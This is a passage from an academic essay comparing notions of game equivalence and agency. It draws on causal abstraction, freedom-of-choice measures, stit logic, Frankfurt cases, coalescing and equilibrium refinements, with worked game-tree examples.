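The theory of causal abstraction states when a less detailed model is still faithful to a more detailed one. In *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017), Rubenstein and colleagues define exact transformations, which show that two models can be causally consistent descriptions of one system. Beckers and Halpern develop the idea further in *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018). We need a map τ from detailed states to coarse ones, and a map ω from detailed interventions to coarse ones, such that for every permitted intervention *i*

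τ(result of *i* in the detailed model) = result of ω(*i*) in the coarse model.

In a causal abstraction, intervening and then simplifying must give the same result as simplifying and then intervening. An abstraction is constructive if it sorts the detailed variables into separate clusters, one for each coarse variable and perhaps one that it ignores, and computes each coarse variable from its own cluster alone. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) calls constructive abstraction a central and perhaps the paradigmatic notion of causal abstraction.

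The merged shop game is a constructive abstraction of the two-step game that groups entry and size into one cluster. *Aligning Graphical and Functional Causal Abstractions* (2024) restates Beckers and Halpern's rule that an intervention on the detailed model has a counterpart in the coarse model only if the states it allows translate into exactly the states that some intervention on the coarse model allows.

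| Intervention in the two-step game | Plans it leaves possible | Counterpart in the merged game |
|---|---|---|
| Force the firm to stay out | stay out | force "stay out" |
| Force entry with a small shop | small shop | force "small shop" |
| Force entry with a large shop | large shop | force "large shop" |
| Force entry, leave size to the firm | small shop or large shop | none |
| Fix a small size, leave entry to the firm | stay out or small shop | none |

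The merged game therefore faithfully represents the interventions in the top three rows but cannot represent the other two. Identifying what the merger loses is more precise than calling the games "same" or "different". It does not settle whether the loss affects the firm's agency, or how coalescing affects predictions about play.

We could not also combine the two shop sizes into a single value, "enter", because forcing that value would no longer determine whether competition was mild or fierce. Even with a suitable grouping of variables, the coarse model must have the right causal relations. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) combines two yes-or-no variables into one that records whether at least one of them is "yes", and finds that one coarse model with this variable is faithful while another is not.

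A faithful abstraction doesn't always group the detailed variables into separate clusters, one for each coarse variable. An abstraction that does is called constructive, and one in which every possible coarse intervention has a detailed counterpart is called strong. Beckers and Halpern conjectured that, under minor technical conditions, every strong abstraction is constructive. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples of strong abstractions that are not. For coarse models that are only nearly faithful, *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) measures the error using a distance between states. Such an error could also be used to measure how similar two games are, based on the effects of interventions instead of the shape of the trees.

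### Who chooses the variables?

A critic can object that the causal view is circular, because whoever lists the variables and permitted interventions has already decided which differences count. The entry games differ if the list includes the incumbent's response, but they are the same if it includes only the market and nobody asks how the firms choose their rules.

The literature contains plenty of support for this objection. To convert a tree into a diagram, Hammond and colleagues first group its information sets into "intervention sets", each containing the places where a player makes what is really the same choice. In the E-first tree, A's two nodes could be one variable, "A's move", or two variables that someone could change separately. The tree doesn't determine which is right. Rubenstein and colleagues write that there is no such thing as a "correct" model, and they give no criterion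 for choosing among exact transformations.

Even the test for agents depends on which variables the model includes. Kenton and colleagues describe a designer's blueprint, the thermometer built from it, and whether the thermometer's readings are correct. With all three in the model, their procedure classifies the blueprint as a decision and correctness as its goal. It classifies the thermometer as the decision if the blueprint is left out, and as the goal if correctness is left out. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) adds that one can write essentially the same causal model with or without mechanism variables, and that the procedure finds an agent only in the version that has them. The paper avoids this arbitrary choice by defining goal-directedness in ordinary causal models, but the modeller must still choose the other variables.

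Kenton and colleagues limit this choice by requiring a clear procedure for measuring each variable and for intervening on it. A variable's values must cover every possibility without overlapping, and no value of one variable may rule out a value of another. The last condition explains why the incumbent needs an idle response when the entrant stays out. If its response were "no move" in exactly those cases, staying out would rule out "fight" and "share".

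The rules of a game narrow the choice of variables further, because they specify which moves each player can make. In *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025) start from a causal model and build a game in which every move is an intervention on a variable that some player controls. A list that left out one of these variables would omit moves that a player can make.

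Choosing the variables also doesn't determine what an experiment will find. We can decide to record the incumbent's response, but whether it changes when someone forces a rival to enter depends on the incumbent and what it can see. The objection therefore counts against a single notion of sameness for all purposes, much as dependence on a chosen frame does for Cartesian frames. It counts less against the claim that two games are the same for a stated set of interventions. For example, a city that can order a firm to open a shop but can't dictate its size needs the two-step game, while an owner who can only replace the firm's whole plan can use the merged one.

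## Do duplicate and mirror-image options add agency?

If two options always lead to the same result, having both seems no better than having one. Riggins and McPherson rely on this idea when they prune redundant decisions, as do Garrabrant and colleagues when they merge identical rows of a table. But the two approaches give opposite answers for the idle-button pair because they use different tests for whether two results are the same.

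### The idle-button pair

In the tree with idle buttons, Ben sees which button Ana pressed before he chooses x or y.

```
Ana
├─ red → Ben
│        ├─ x
│        └─ y
└─ green → Ben
           ├─ x
           └─ y
```

In the tree without buttons, Ben simply chooses.

```
Ben
├─ x
└─ y
```

The two trees are the same under agency equivalence. Ben faces the same choice between the same outcomes after either button, so symmetry pruning deletes one of his two nodes and puts both "red" and "green" on the edge to the other. Ana's two decisions now share an edge, so one is redundant. That leaves her with a compulsory move, which counts as bookkeeping, and removing it produces the second tree.

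The players' powers are also the same, but the strategic forms differ. The table has two cells without the buttons and eight with them.

| | Ben: always x | Ben: x after red, y after green | Ben: y after red, x after green | Ben: always y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: red | x | x | y | y |
| Ana: green | x | y | x | y |

No two rows or columns are alike, so nothing merges, and the Cartesian frames differ too.

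The pruning treats the two buttons as duplicates because the same things can happen after each. The table still distinguishes them because it shows what does happen under each of Ben's plans, and two of those plans depend on the button. Deleting strategies that a player could imitate by randomising doesn't remove these plans either. If Ben tosses a coin between "always x" and "always y", the result is random whichever button Ana presses, whereas "x after red, y after green" lets her choose the result.

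Basic powers also separate the trees, because each of Ben's two responsive plans leaves exactly {x, y} possible. Van Benthem and colleagues use an equivalent pair of trees to show that basic powers violate the law of logic that "G and G" is equivalent to "G". In their algebra of games, "and" stands for a choice by one of the players, so "G and G" is a choice between two copies of G, which can give the other player a new basic power.

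If Ana gets a third visible button, the reduced strategic form changes again, because Ben has eight strategies instead of four and Ana has three instead of two. But Ben's basic powers are still {x}, {y} and {x, y}. In general, if Ana has *n* visible buttons, Ben's basic powers are all the non-empty sets of at most *n* of his options, so extra buttons add basic powers only until there are as many buttons as options.

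### What an idle move can communicate

Suppose x is tea and y is coffee. Ben wants to bring Ana the drink she would like, but he thinks it is equally likely to be tea or coffee. He has an even chance of getting it right without the buttons, but with them he can bring tea after red and coffee after green. If Ana knows this, she always gets the drink she wants.

The button gives nobody a new power in the usual sense, since Ben could already bring either drink. But it does give him a way to let Ana decide. Her influence depends on his cooperation, because he can ignore the button whenever he likes, so it is misleading to say that the button gives her control.

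Cheap talk, the economists' term for messages that are free to send and bind nobody, can also help people coordinate. If Ana and Ben separately choose at random between a north café and a south café, they meet half the time. If Ana can first press one of two buttons, marked "north" and "south", where Ben can see, they can meet every time. Agency equivalence removes these buttons too, because the same game follows whichever one she presses. Comparing what the two can force as a group doesn't reveal the buttons' benefit, because as a group they could already ensure a meeting by choosing the same café.

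The button works only if both players know what it means. If the buttons are just red and green and the players have no shared history, Ben can't tell which café red stands for. The philosophers David Lewis and Brian Skyrms studied how arbitrary signals like these acquire meaning.

Labels can even help people coordinate without communicating. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling described asking people where they would go to meet someone in New York if they could not communicate, and many chose Grand Central Station. He called such conspicuous choices focal points. In a game form, two meeting places are mirror images if going to the same one always leads to "meet" and going to different ones always leads to "miss". Agency equivalence and the reduced strategic form keep both options here, since neither player can drop a place without changing the table. However, they allow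 the moves to be renamed, so they cannot distinguish a famous place from one that is not. Bisimulation can distinguish them if the labels are part of the description.

Signals are less useful when interests conflict. In a two-player game with perfect information and strictly opposed interests, the result of best play depends only on what each player can force. Pruning a visible idle move doesn't affect what they can force, so it is harmless. In tic-tac-toe, which is a game of this kind, the four corner openings amount to one type of opening plus a visible signal of which corner X chose. O could plan to defend properly after one corner and lose on purpose after another, but a player who is trying to win has no reason to.

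This supports Riggins and McPherson's treatment of the corners, but it doesn't extend to games where players share interests. In bridge, a defender who cannot win a trick can often choose which low card to play, and partners use that choice to signal what they hold. Deleting all but one of the losing cards would leave the result of the trick unchanged but remove the signal.

### Counting options

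Economists and philosophers who study freedom of choice work on a simpler version of the problem, with one person and a set of options. The lecture slides *Freedom* (Ryan, 2012) start with a finite set *X* and rank its non-empty subsets by how much freedom each offers. A set cannot contain the same item twice, so the ranking never counts exact duplicates. But whoever defines *X* must first decide whether pressing red and pressing green are one item or two.

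Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three axioms:

- Indifference between no-choice situations: any two sets with a single option offer the same freedom.
- Strict monotonicity: two different options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
- Independence: adding the same new option to two sets does not change how they compare.

They proved that any transitive ranking that satisfies all three must order sets by their number of options. Small sets illustrate the reasoning. The first axiom makes {a} and {b} equal. By the third, adding c to both keeps them equal, so {a, c} and {b, c} are equal, and repeating such steps makes all sets of two equal. The second axiom ranks {a, b} above {a}, so the third ranks {a, b, c} above {a, c}. The same argument works for larger sets.

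Each axiom rules out a different way of ranking sets. Without the first, we could give better options more weight. Without the second, we could rank all sets equally. Without the third, we could give less weight to an option that resembles one already available.

The third axiom, independence, gives questionable results for near-duplicates. Suppose a traveller can take a tram, a red taxi or a blue taxi. Having only the tram offers as much freedom as having only the red taxi. If we add the blue taxi to both, independence requires {tram, blue taxi} and {red taxi, blue taxi} to offer equal freedom. Most people would probably say that the first set offers more. Pattanaik and Xu themselves call the counting principle "naive", and their theorem is perhaps most useful for showing which assumptions lead to it.

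Peter Jones and Robert Sugden argued in 1982 that a choice is significant only if reasonable people could differ over which option to take. By this standard, two taxis that differ only in colour add little, and so do two buttons that nobody sees. Visible buttons can matter, because if Ben responds to them, people who want different drinks would have reason to press different buttons.

Amartya Sen objected that if we measure freedom by counting options, three terrible ones offer as much freedom as three excellent ones. Bervoets (2006), in *Freedom of Choice in a Social Context*, quotes Sen's view that the freedom a menu offers must depend on "how I value the elements included in that menu". For Sen, we cannot measure the value of Ana's buttons without asking what she thinks of the drinks.

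Ian Carter defended the opposite position, most fully in *A Measure of Freedom* (1999). He argued that freedom has value as such, in addition to the value of the particular things people are free to do. One reason is that nobody knows in advance which options will turn out to be valuable. Carter also wanted to measure the extent of available actions physically, and pressing a red button is physically different from pressing a green one. On this view, even an unseen button could add a little freedom.

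Carter's argument from ignorance is weaker for an idle button in a fully specified game. If someone might connect the button later, or if Ben might start watching, that possibility belongs in the tree, and the button is no longer idle. If the tree is complete, we know the button will never be useful. The argument therefore supports keeping apparent duplicates mainly when the description of the game may be incomplete, as it usually is in practice.

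### Comparing the freedom in whole games

Counting options becomes harder when several people act, because what an option leads to can depend on what others do. In an example from Bervoets, a new law lets people hunt in a forest where their neighbour enjoys walking. The walker has the same options as before, but may now be shot while walking. New options for others can also help a person, as when doctors gain the right to use modern medicine.

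One response is to compare what the rules let people force. In *Effectivity functions, game forms, games, and rights*, Peleg (1998) represents a constitution by the powers it gives to individuals and groups, and any game form with exactly those powers represents the same constitution. In one example, two people each have the right to choose a white or a blue shirt. If they choose simultaneously, each can determine the colour of their own shirt. If the second person sees the first person's shirt before choosing, the second person can also force the two shirts to match. Because of this extra power, the sequential version does not represent the original rights.

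The idle-button tree has the same shape as this sequential version, with Ana's button in place of the first shirt and Ben's choice in place of the second. The only difference is that Peleg's outcomes record both choices, whereas x and y record only Ben's. If we also record the button, Ben can force the set {red and x, green and y} when he sees the button, but not when he doesn't. Agency equivalence then also keeps the button, because the outcomes that can follow red differ from those that can follow green. Whether two options are duplicates depends on how much detail the outcomes record, as with the worlds of a Cartesian frame.

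Comparing powers can be useful even though it ignores some signals. Peleg shows that if the first person wants the shirts to differ and the second wants them to match, no game form representing the original rights has an equilibrium without randomisation. Neither person can force the result they want, so whoever is dissatisfied with an outcome always has a better reply. This argument uses only the players' powers, so it applies to every game form with those powers. In *Rights as alternative game forms*, Deb (2004) distinguishes power from two other dimensions of rights, protocol and autonomy, and shows that a list of powers captures everything relevant to rights only under a certain condition.

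Bervoets compares game forms by the outcomes that matter most to one person. The Max criterion compares them by the best outcome that can occur, and the MaxMin criterion by the best outcome the person can guarantee. In one example, a considerate non-smoker can eat in a restaurant where nobody smokes or in one with a smoking area. The non-smoker is pleased if others smoke a little but can't enjoy the meal if they smoke a lot. Max favours the restaurant with the smoking area, and MaxMin favours the smoke-free one.

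The idle buttons don't change the result under either criterion. If Ana prefers x, then in both trees her best possible outcome is x and the best she can guarantee is y. Ben's best possible outcome and best guaranteed outcome are both his favourite, with or without the buttons. But the criteria exclude much more than duplicates, because one of their shared axioms implies that an option worse than what someone already has adds no freedom. Bervoets acknowledges that relying on a single outcome is a serious limitation, and suggests criteria that add up the values of all outcomes.

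In *An Axiomatic Approach to Predictability of Outcomes in an Interactive Setting*, Bervoets (2009) ignores preferences and counts how many outcomes each strategy leaves possible. The CardMin criterion compares the smallest of these numbers in each game, and the CardMax criterion compares the largest. For both, a lower number means a more predictable game. Without buttons, each of Ben's strategies leaves one outcome possible. With buttons, two of his strategies leave one outcome possible and the other two leave both. CardMin therefore ranks the trees equally, but CardMax ranks the tree with buttons as less predictable for Ben because of the plan that gives him a new basic power, even though he is free not to use it.

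All these criteria depend only on the rules. *Measuring Freedom in Games* (Rommeswinkel, 2021) also uses information about how people behave. Its main example is a simplified model of bus travel in segregated Montgomery, Alabama, in the early 1950s. A black passenger could legally refuse to give up a seat to a white passenger, but few did, because refusal could lead to arrest and the loss of a job. A list of legal options would therefore overstate these passengers' freedom.

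Rommeswinkel measures a player's freedom by the mutual information between the player's strategy *s* and the outcome *o*:

I = ∑ Pr(*s*, *o*) log₂ [Pr(*s*, *o*) / (Pr(*s*) Pr(*o*))]

This measure is the average amount of information, in bits, that we gain about the outcome by learning the player's strategy. It is zero if the strategy doesn't affect the probabilities of the outcomes. If Ana presses each button half the time, the measure depends on how Ben behaves.

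| Ben's behaviour | Ana's freedom | Ben's freedom |
|---|---|---|
| ignores the button, equally likely to choose x or y | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| always chooses x after red and y after green | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| equally likely to follow that plan or its reverse | 0 bits | 0 bits |

In the first row, Ana's buttons are duplicates. In the second, her choice of button determines the result, and freedom has moved from Ben to Ana. In the third, the result depends on both players' choices, and knowing only one of them gives us no information about it.

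This approach explains why both verdicts on the buttons can seem right, since whether Ana's choice matters depends on what Ben does. But it measures how people use a game as well as what the game permits. If Ben always brought tea because he liked making it, his measured freedom would be zero even if he could have brought coffee. Rommeswinkel partly avoids this by treating a player as a role that different people may fill, so the variation comes from their different choices. Even so, adding an option that nobody takes doesn't change the measure, whereas Pattanaik and Xu's rule counts that option in full.

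### Which duplicates can go

The equivalence notions give the same result when a single move has two names, but they differ on most other duplicates. In the table, "drop" means that removing the duplicate leaves an equivalent game under that notion. The outcomes do not record which duplicate the player chose.

| Duplicate | Agency equivalence | Powers | Basic powers | Reduced strategic form | Behavioural equivalence |
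|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two names for one move | drop | drop | drop | drop | drop |
| Two final moves with the same outcome | drop | drop | drop | drop | keep |
| Idle buttons that nobody else sees | drop | drop | drop | drop | keep |
| Two idle buttons that Ben sees before choosing x or y | drop | drop | keep | keep | keep |
| A third such button | drop | drop | drop | keep | keep |

Cartesian frames agree with the reduced strategic form if worlds are outcomes, and with behavioural equivalence if worlds are paths. Behavioural equivalence keeps even the duplicates in the second and third rows. This seems too strict for questions about agency unless someone cares about the path itself.

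The visible buttons are the harder case. A cautious rule would delete a duplicate only if nobody who moves later can tell which option the player chose, as Thompson's transformations also require. Adding this condition to agency equivalence would preserve signals but also restore most of the mirror-image moves in tic-tac-toe, because each player sees where the other has moved. Riggins and McPherson's rule therefore suits two-player contests better, and the cautious rule suits games in which players may want to cooperate.

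## Do forced moves and merged moves change agency?

At a forced move, the player has only one legal option. Most equivalence notions ignore forced moves because they add no strategies for the player and no paths to the tree. Merging two consecutive moves by the same player also preserves that player's plans, but theories of rational play disagree about whether the merge is harmless.

### Who carries out a forced step

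Agency equivalence prunes forced steps because it treats them as mere bookkeeping, and Riggins and McPherson add that it doesn't matter which player carries them out. They replace a node's decision matrix with an empty one once every player there has only one decision left, and all empty matrices match. A game in which Ana has to flip a coin therefore matches one in which Ben has to flip it.

Deleting forced moves requires more care in games with hidden information. Suppose the rules of a card game oblige Ben to play a heart, and he has only one. Ana can't see his hand, so she doesn't know whether he had a choice. If we delete his forced move, she must not notice that he skipped a decision, or she will learn something about his cards.

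Forced moves count as agency under one definition from research on interactive stories. *Analysing the Narrative Paradox through Formal Models and Properties in Interactive Narrative* (Clerc, Sallak and colleagues, 2026) represents a story as a set of states. Some transitions between states are actions that the player can propose, and others are events that only the software can trigger. The paper's formal condition for player agency is that every state *s* that doesn't end the story has at least one action *a* for which the next state γ(*s*, *a*) is defined.

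A story with exactly one action in each state meets this condition, even if the player can only click through to a single ending, while a story with many real choices fails it if one scene plays by itself. Adding a "continue" button to that scene would satisfy the condition, but the bookkeeping pruning would remove the button. The condition measures whether players take part in every step, whereas agency equivalence measures whether they have anything to decide. Clerc and colleagues set aside a richer meaning of agency, the power to take meaningful actions and see their results, because studying it requires human participants.

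A single available action isn't strictly a forced move in their model, because the player can also propose nothing and let the software pick what happens next. If that leads to a different position than the action would, the player has two options, acting and waiting, and a game tree should show both.

Clerc and colleagues also measure how often the software accepts what the player proposes. They had a language model play the hunter in a version of *Little Red Riding Hood*, with 100 runs for each of three ways of managing the story:

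| How the software manages the story | Average share of proposals accepted |
|---|---|
| Invents new actions to fit the player's proposals | 49% |
| Accepts only actions in the script | 11% |
| Accepts only actions in the script, and blocks those that lead to a dead end | 19% |

The third manager has the stricter rule but accepted a larger share of proposals than the second, presumably because its stories passed through different states and prompted different proposals. The measure therefore depends on what players ask for as well as what the software allows. A player who always proposed the only available action could score 100%. Clerc and colleagues acknowledge that the measure leaves out how choices actually affect the story.

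### Seeing to it that something happens

Logicians have a more demanding account of agency. In *Backwards and Forwards in the Modal Logic of Agency*, Nuel Belnap (1991) traces the idea of a logic of "doing so that something is the case" to Anselm of Canterbury, around 1100. He credits Lennart Åqvist with first suggesting, in the 1970s, that game trees could help explain agency. Belnap, Michael Perloff and Ming Xu developed this idea into stit logic, named after the phrase "sees to it that".

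Horty and Belnap (1995), in *The deliberative stit*, study a version with two conditions. By making a choice at a node, a player deliberatively sees to it that *A* if

- *A* is true on every path that the choice leaves open
- *A* is false on some other path through the node.

The first condition is that the choice guarantees *A*. The second rules out credit for what would have happened anyway, but it doesn't require that the player could have prevented *A*. Suppose Ana can either take the coin or call for a toss. If she takes it, she sees to it that she gets the coin, because Ben might have won the toss. This holds even though she had no way to guarantee that Ben would get it.

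At a forced move, the two conditions can't both hold. The player's only option leaves open every path through the node, so if *A* is true on all of these, it is false on none. Players therefore never deliberatively see to anything by making a forced move. They can't refrain from anything either. Belnap wanted a logic that could handle sentences such as "Jones refrained from buttering the toast", and stit logicians analyse refraining as seeing to it that one does not see to something, which also requires a second option.

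Stit logic thus supports Riggins and McPherson's view that it doesn't matter who carries out a forced step. If Ana calls for a toss and Ben then has to flip the coin, the agent is Ana, because she, not Ben, sees to it that someone flips the coin. Pruning removes only Ben's move, so Ana's stays in the tree.

### Responsibility without alternatives

People sometimes seem responsible for an action even though they had no alternative. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described such cases in 1969 to refute the principle that people are morally responsible only for what they could have avoided. Suppose Ana is deciding whether to give her coin to Ben. Clara wants Ben to have it, and will make Ana hand it over if Ana is about to keep it. Ana gives Ben the coin of her own accord, so Clara does nothing.

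```
Ana
├─ gives it away → Ben gets the coin
└─ is about to keep it → Clara intervenes → Ben gets the coin
```

Ben was bound to get the coin, yet Ana seems to deserve his thanks. If the outcomes record only who gets the coin, agency equivalence reduces this tree to a single endpoint and leaves Ana no agency. The reduced strategic form also leaves her nothing to choose. In stit logic, she doesn't see to it that Ben gets the coin, because he gets it on every path.

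Ana does see to it that she gives the coin away without interference, since that is false on the other path. Defenders of the principle reply to Frankfurt in a similar way, saying that Ana is responsible for acting on her own. Behavioural equivalence would also preserve this choice, because it keeps both paths.

Frankfurt's supporters can change the story so that Clara acts on an earlier sign. Perhaps Ana always blushes before deciding to keep something, and Clara would step in as soon as she saw the blush. Ana doesn't blush, so she has only one option when she decides, and a tree would show a forced move. Critics reply that if the sign guarantees her decision, the story assumes that something had already determined what she would do, and opponents may then deny that she is responsible. If the sign doesn't guarantee her decision, she could still have decided otherwise.

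Frankfurt concluded that having no alternative excuses people only if that is the sole reason they acted as they did. We can't apply this test to a game tree, because the tree doesn't record why a player made a move. Deleting forced moves is therefore reasonable when we compare what players can bring about. An equivalence meant for assigning praise and blame would have to keep some forced moves and record the players' reasons for making them.

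### One choice among three, or two choices in a row

Agency equivalence, like coalescing, merges a player's consecutive decisions. Kohlberg and Mertens accepted coalescing, and used games like this one to show how it can change the answers that some theories of rational play give. Player 1 chooses T, M or B. T ends the game. After M or B, player 2 picks L or R without knowing which of the two player 1 chose. Player 1's payoff comes first.

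```
Player 1
├─ T → (2, 0)
├─ M → Player 2*
│      ├─ L → (3, 1)
│      └─ R → (0, 0)
└─ B → Player 2*
       ├─ L → (1, 0)
       └─ R → (−1, 1)
```

If player 1 expects R, T is the best choice, because M would give 0 and B −1. R is a sensible reply if player 2 thinks B is at least as likely as M. But if player 1 was going to choose T, player 2 did not expect to move, so it is unclear what player 2 should believe.

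Sequential equilibrium requires each player's choices to be best given their beliefs. The beliefs must also be the limit of those that would arise if players made every possible mistake with a small probability. Suppose player 1 chooses B by mistake with probability ε and M with probability ε². If T has not occurred, the probability of M is

ε² / (ε + ε²) = ε / (1 + ε),

which approaches zero as mistakes become rarer. Player 2 may therefore believe that player 1 chose B, and respond with R. T is then the outcome of a sequential equilibrium.

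In the second tree, player 1 first decides whether to leave T and then chooses between M and B.

```
Player 1
├─ T → (2, 0)
└─ leave T → Player 1
             ├─ M → Player 2*
             │      ├─ L → (3, 1)
             │      └─ R → (0, 0)
             └─ B → Player 2*
                    ├─ L → (1, 0)
                    └─ R → (−1, 1)
```

At the second decision, M gives player 1 more than B whatever player 2 does (3 instead of 1, or 0 instead of −1), so player 1 must choose M there in any sequential equilibrium. If player 1 chooses B by mistake with probability η, player 2 believes that M was chosen with probability 1 − η, however unlikely player 1 was to reject T. Player 2 therefore responds with L, so player 1 can expect 3 from rejecting T, and T is no longer an equilibrium outcome.

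Yet player 1 has the same three plans in both trees, and player 2 has the same information. The trees are the same game under both Thompson's rule and behavioural equivalence. Agency equivalence has no information sets, so it would have to represent the choices between M and B and between L and R as a joint decision. The trees would then not be equivalent, because agency equivalence merges a player's consecutive decisions only if nobody else is deciding at the same time.

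### The reply from the strategic form

Defenders of coalescing blame sequential equilibrium for the discrepancy. Both trees reduce to the same table:

| | Player 2: L | Player 2: R |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: T | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Player 1: M | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1: B | 1, 0 | −1, 1 |

Proper equilibrium needs only this table. If one strategy is worse than another, its probability is at most ε times that of the better one, and we let ε shrink to zero. B is always worse than M, so

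Pr(B) ≤ ε × Pr(M).

L gives player 2 an expected payoff of Pr(M), and R gives Pr(B). Since M is more likely than B, R is the worse reply, and its probability is at most ε times that of L. M then gives player 1 an expected payoff of nearly 3, while T gives only 2. In both trees, the only proper equilibrium is for player 1 to choose M and player 2 to choose L.

We can also find the second tree's subgame in the table. If player 1 chooses T, player 2's choice makes no difference, so the lower two rows have the strategic independence that Swinkels and colleagues identified. In those rows, player 1 does better with M than with B, and L is player 2's best reply to M.

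A third argument is that player 1 moved deliberately. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2024) contrast two ways of reacting to a surprise. Under backward induction, players expect rational play in future even if past moves looked irrational, which makes sense if those moves were mistakes. Under forward induction, they look for a rational explanation of the past moves. Player 1 gave up a guaranteed payoff of 2, and B can never give more than 1, so the only sensible explanation is that player 1 chose M and hopes for 3. Player 2 should therefore respond with L in either tree.

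### Slips and changes of mind

These arguments are less convincing if mistakes are physical slips. Suppose player 1 moves by pressing one of three buttons, T, M or B, and B is next to T. Player 1 aims for T but accidentally hits B twice as often as M. If player 2 learns only that player 1 did not press T, the probability of M is ⅓. Player 2's expected payoff is then ⅓ from L and ⅔ from R, so R is the better reply.

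On a machine that shows two questions in turn, a slip at the first question is less serious, because player 1 can still choose M at the second. Player 2 expects this and responds with L. Separate moves therefore give player 1 a chance to recover from an error that a single move doesn't give. As with peeking, supporters of the strategic form can reply that the tree should include the slips, here as chance moves.

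Merging two moves can also let a player bind herself when her preferences would change between them. Suppose Ana would rather eat salad at a restaurant than stay at home, and would rather stay at home than eat cake. Once she is at the restaurant, though, she prefers cake to salad. If she can order by phone when she books the table, the two decisions merge, and she goes out and has salad. If she has to order at the table, she foresees that she would choose cake, so she stays at home.

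This matters for experiments in which people state a complete plan before play begins. Battigalli (2024) notes in *Cognitive Hierarchies and the Strategy Method* that this procedure isn't valid if participants' preferences change during play, or if others believe they do.

### One player as several agents

We can model such changes by treating Ana at home and Ana at the restaurant as two different agents. Selten (1975), in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, introduced a similar device for studying mistakes. He argued that the strategic form is inadequate for this because we cannot tell from it whether an equilibrium is subgame perfect. His agent normal form assigns each information set to a separate agent, who receives the same payoff as the original player. In the game with T, M and B, player 1 is one agent in the first tree and two in the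 second.

An agent has to allow for slips by the player's other agents. Suppose Ana can either do a simple task herself or hand it to Ben, and both want it done correctly. In the strategic form, "do it herself, correctly" weakly dominates handing it over, because it succeeds whatever Ben does. But Ana's first agent hands the task to Ben if it thinks her second agent is more likely to slip than he is. If Ana chose among "do it correctly", "do it wrongly" and "hand it over" in a single move, she would do the task herself.

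Handing over the task can thus be part of a perfect equilibrium in Selten's sense, even though it is a dominated strategy in the table. Blume and Meier (2019) point out in *Perfect quasi-perfect equilibrium* that such perfect equilibria can include dominated strategies. In *Two examples of strategic equilibrium*, Mertens (1995) gives a game in which each player has a single dominant strategy, yet playing these strategies is not a perfect equilibrium in Selten's sense.

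Mertens suggests that quasi-perfect equilibrium may be the better concept. It assumes that players guard against other people's slips but not against their own later ones, so Ana would do the task herself. Blume and Meier show that a quasi-perfect equilibrium can involve choices that are dominated in the agent form, which is the reverse problem. They propose a stricter concept that avoids dominated choices in both forms, and know of no other that does.

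### Tying decisions to one player

The agent form splits a player into separate decision-makers. Open games, which build large games out of small components, start from separate decisions and have to group those decisions by player. In *Translating Extensive Form Games to Open Games with Agency*, Capucci, Ghani and colleagues (2022) explain that open games originally had no explicit notion of a player. They use two trees of the same shape to show why that notion is necessary.

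```
Player 1
├─ L → Player 2
│      ├─ L → (1, 3)
│      └─ R → (4, 0)
└─ R → Player 1, or player 3
       ├─ L → (0, 0)
       └─ R → (8, 5)
```

The payoffs are for players 1 and 2. In one version, player 1 also makes the lower decision. In the other, player 3 makes it and always gets the same payoff as player 1.

Suppose every decision is L, so that player 1 gets 1. With three players, this is an equilibrium, because player 1 would get 0 by switching to R alone, and player 3's decision has no effect while player 1 chooses L. Players 1 and 3 have identical interests, but neither can change the other's choice. With two players, it is not an equilibrium, because player 1 makes both of those decisions and can get 8 by switching both to R.

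Capucci and colleagues handle this in two stages. The first builds an arena, which specifies how decisions lead to moves and how payoffs return to whoever made them. When they join two components, someone who decides in both initially appears as two players. An operation called regrouping uses a function *r* to state which of these players *p* are the same person *q*. If Ω*ₚ* is the set of strategies of *p*, the strategies of *q* are

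Ω′*_q* = ∏ Ω*ₚ*, taken over all *p* with *r*(*p*) = *q*.

A strategy for *q* combines one strategy for each decision that belongs to *q*. In the example, player 1's strategies become the four pairs (L, L), (L, R), (R, L) and (R, R).

The second stage assigns each player a selection function, which picks the best strategies given the payoffs. The order of the stages matters because separate selection functions for player 1's two decisions would each evaluate one decision with the other held fixed. Changing either decision alone from L would not raise player 1's payoff. After regrouping, a single function compares whole pairs of decisions and selects (R, R). Capucci and colleagues prove that games built this way have the same equilibria as the original trees, including trees with information sets, where a further step copies a player's choice to every node in the set.

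The difference between the two versions disappears under subgame perfection. Whoever makes the lower decision then chooses R, which gives 8 instead of 0, so player 1 chooses R at the start. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) find that treating a player as several selves does not affect outcomes when players have perfect recall. It does affect outcomes when players forget, and Lambert and colleagues use it to resolve a paradox in which players want to depart from their own plans.

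Tying decisions together therefore differs from merging them. It determines which decisions a player can change at once, but it doesn't remove duplicate plans such as (L, L) and (L, R), which lead to the same result because player 1 never reaches the lower decision under either plan.

### Random players and duplicate plans

The number of duplicate plans can affect predictions about people who reason only a few steps ahead. Battigalli studies Lin and Palfrey's sequential version of the cognitive hierarchy model. This is the model of limited reasoning in which merging two moves turned a safe choice into a trusting one. Players at the lowest level choose at random at every node, and players at each higher level respond to a mixture of the levels below. Battigalli shows that interchange, unlike coalescing, never changes the model's predictions.

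The reason is a matter of counting. If a player has |*A*(*h*)| options at each node *h* and chooses evenly among them, every complete strategy has the probability

∏ 1/|*A*(*h*)| = 1/|*S*|,

where |*S*| is the number of complete strategies. Choosing at random at each node is therefore the same as picking a complete strategy at random. Interchange leaves the full table of strategies unchanged, so the predictions remain the same. Coalescing removes duplicates, and a plan that had more duplicates than the others loses probability.

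In the centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to end the game or pass. A player with up to three turns has eight complete strategies but only four reduced ones, and choosing at random from the eight leads to quite different play from choosing at random from the four.

| Player's plan | Random choice at each turn | Random choice among reduced strategies |
|---|---|---|
| End the game at the first turn | ½ | ¼ |
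| End it at the second turn | ¼ | ¼ |
| End it at the third turn | ⅛ | ¼ |
| Always pass | ⅛ | ¼ |

Battigalli also proves that the model makes the same predictions from the tree and from the reduced table, whatever the payoffs, exactly when each player's reduced strategies all stand for the same number of complete strategies. This is always true if nobody moves more than once on any path. It can also hold in longer games, such as an example in the published paper where one player has 32 complete strategies that form eight groups of four.

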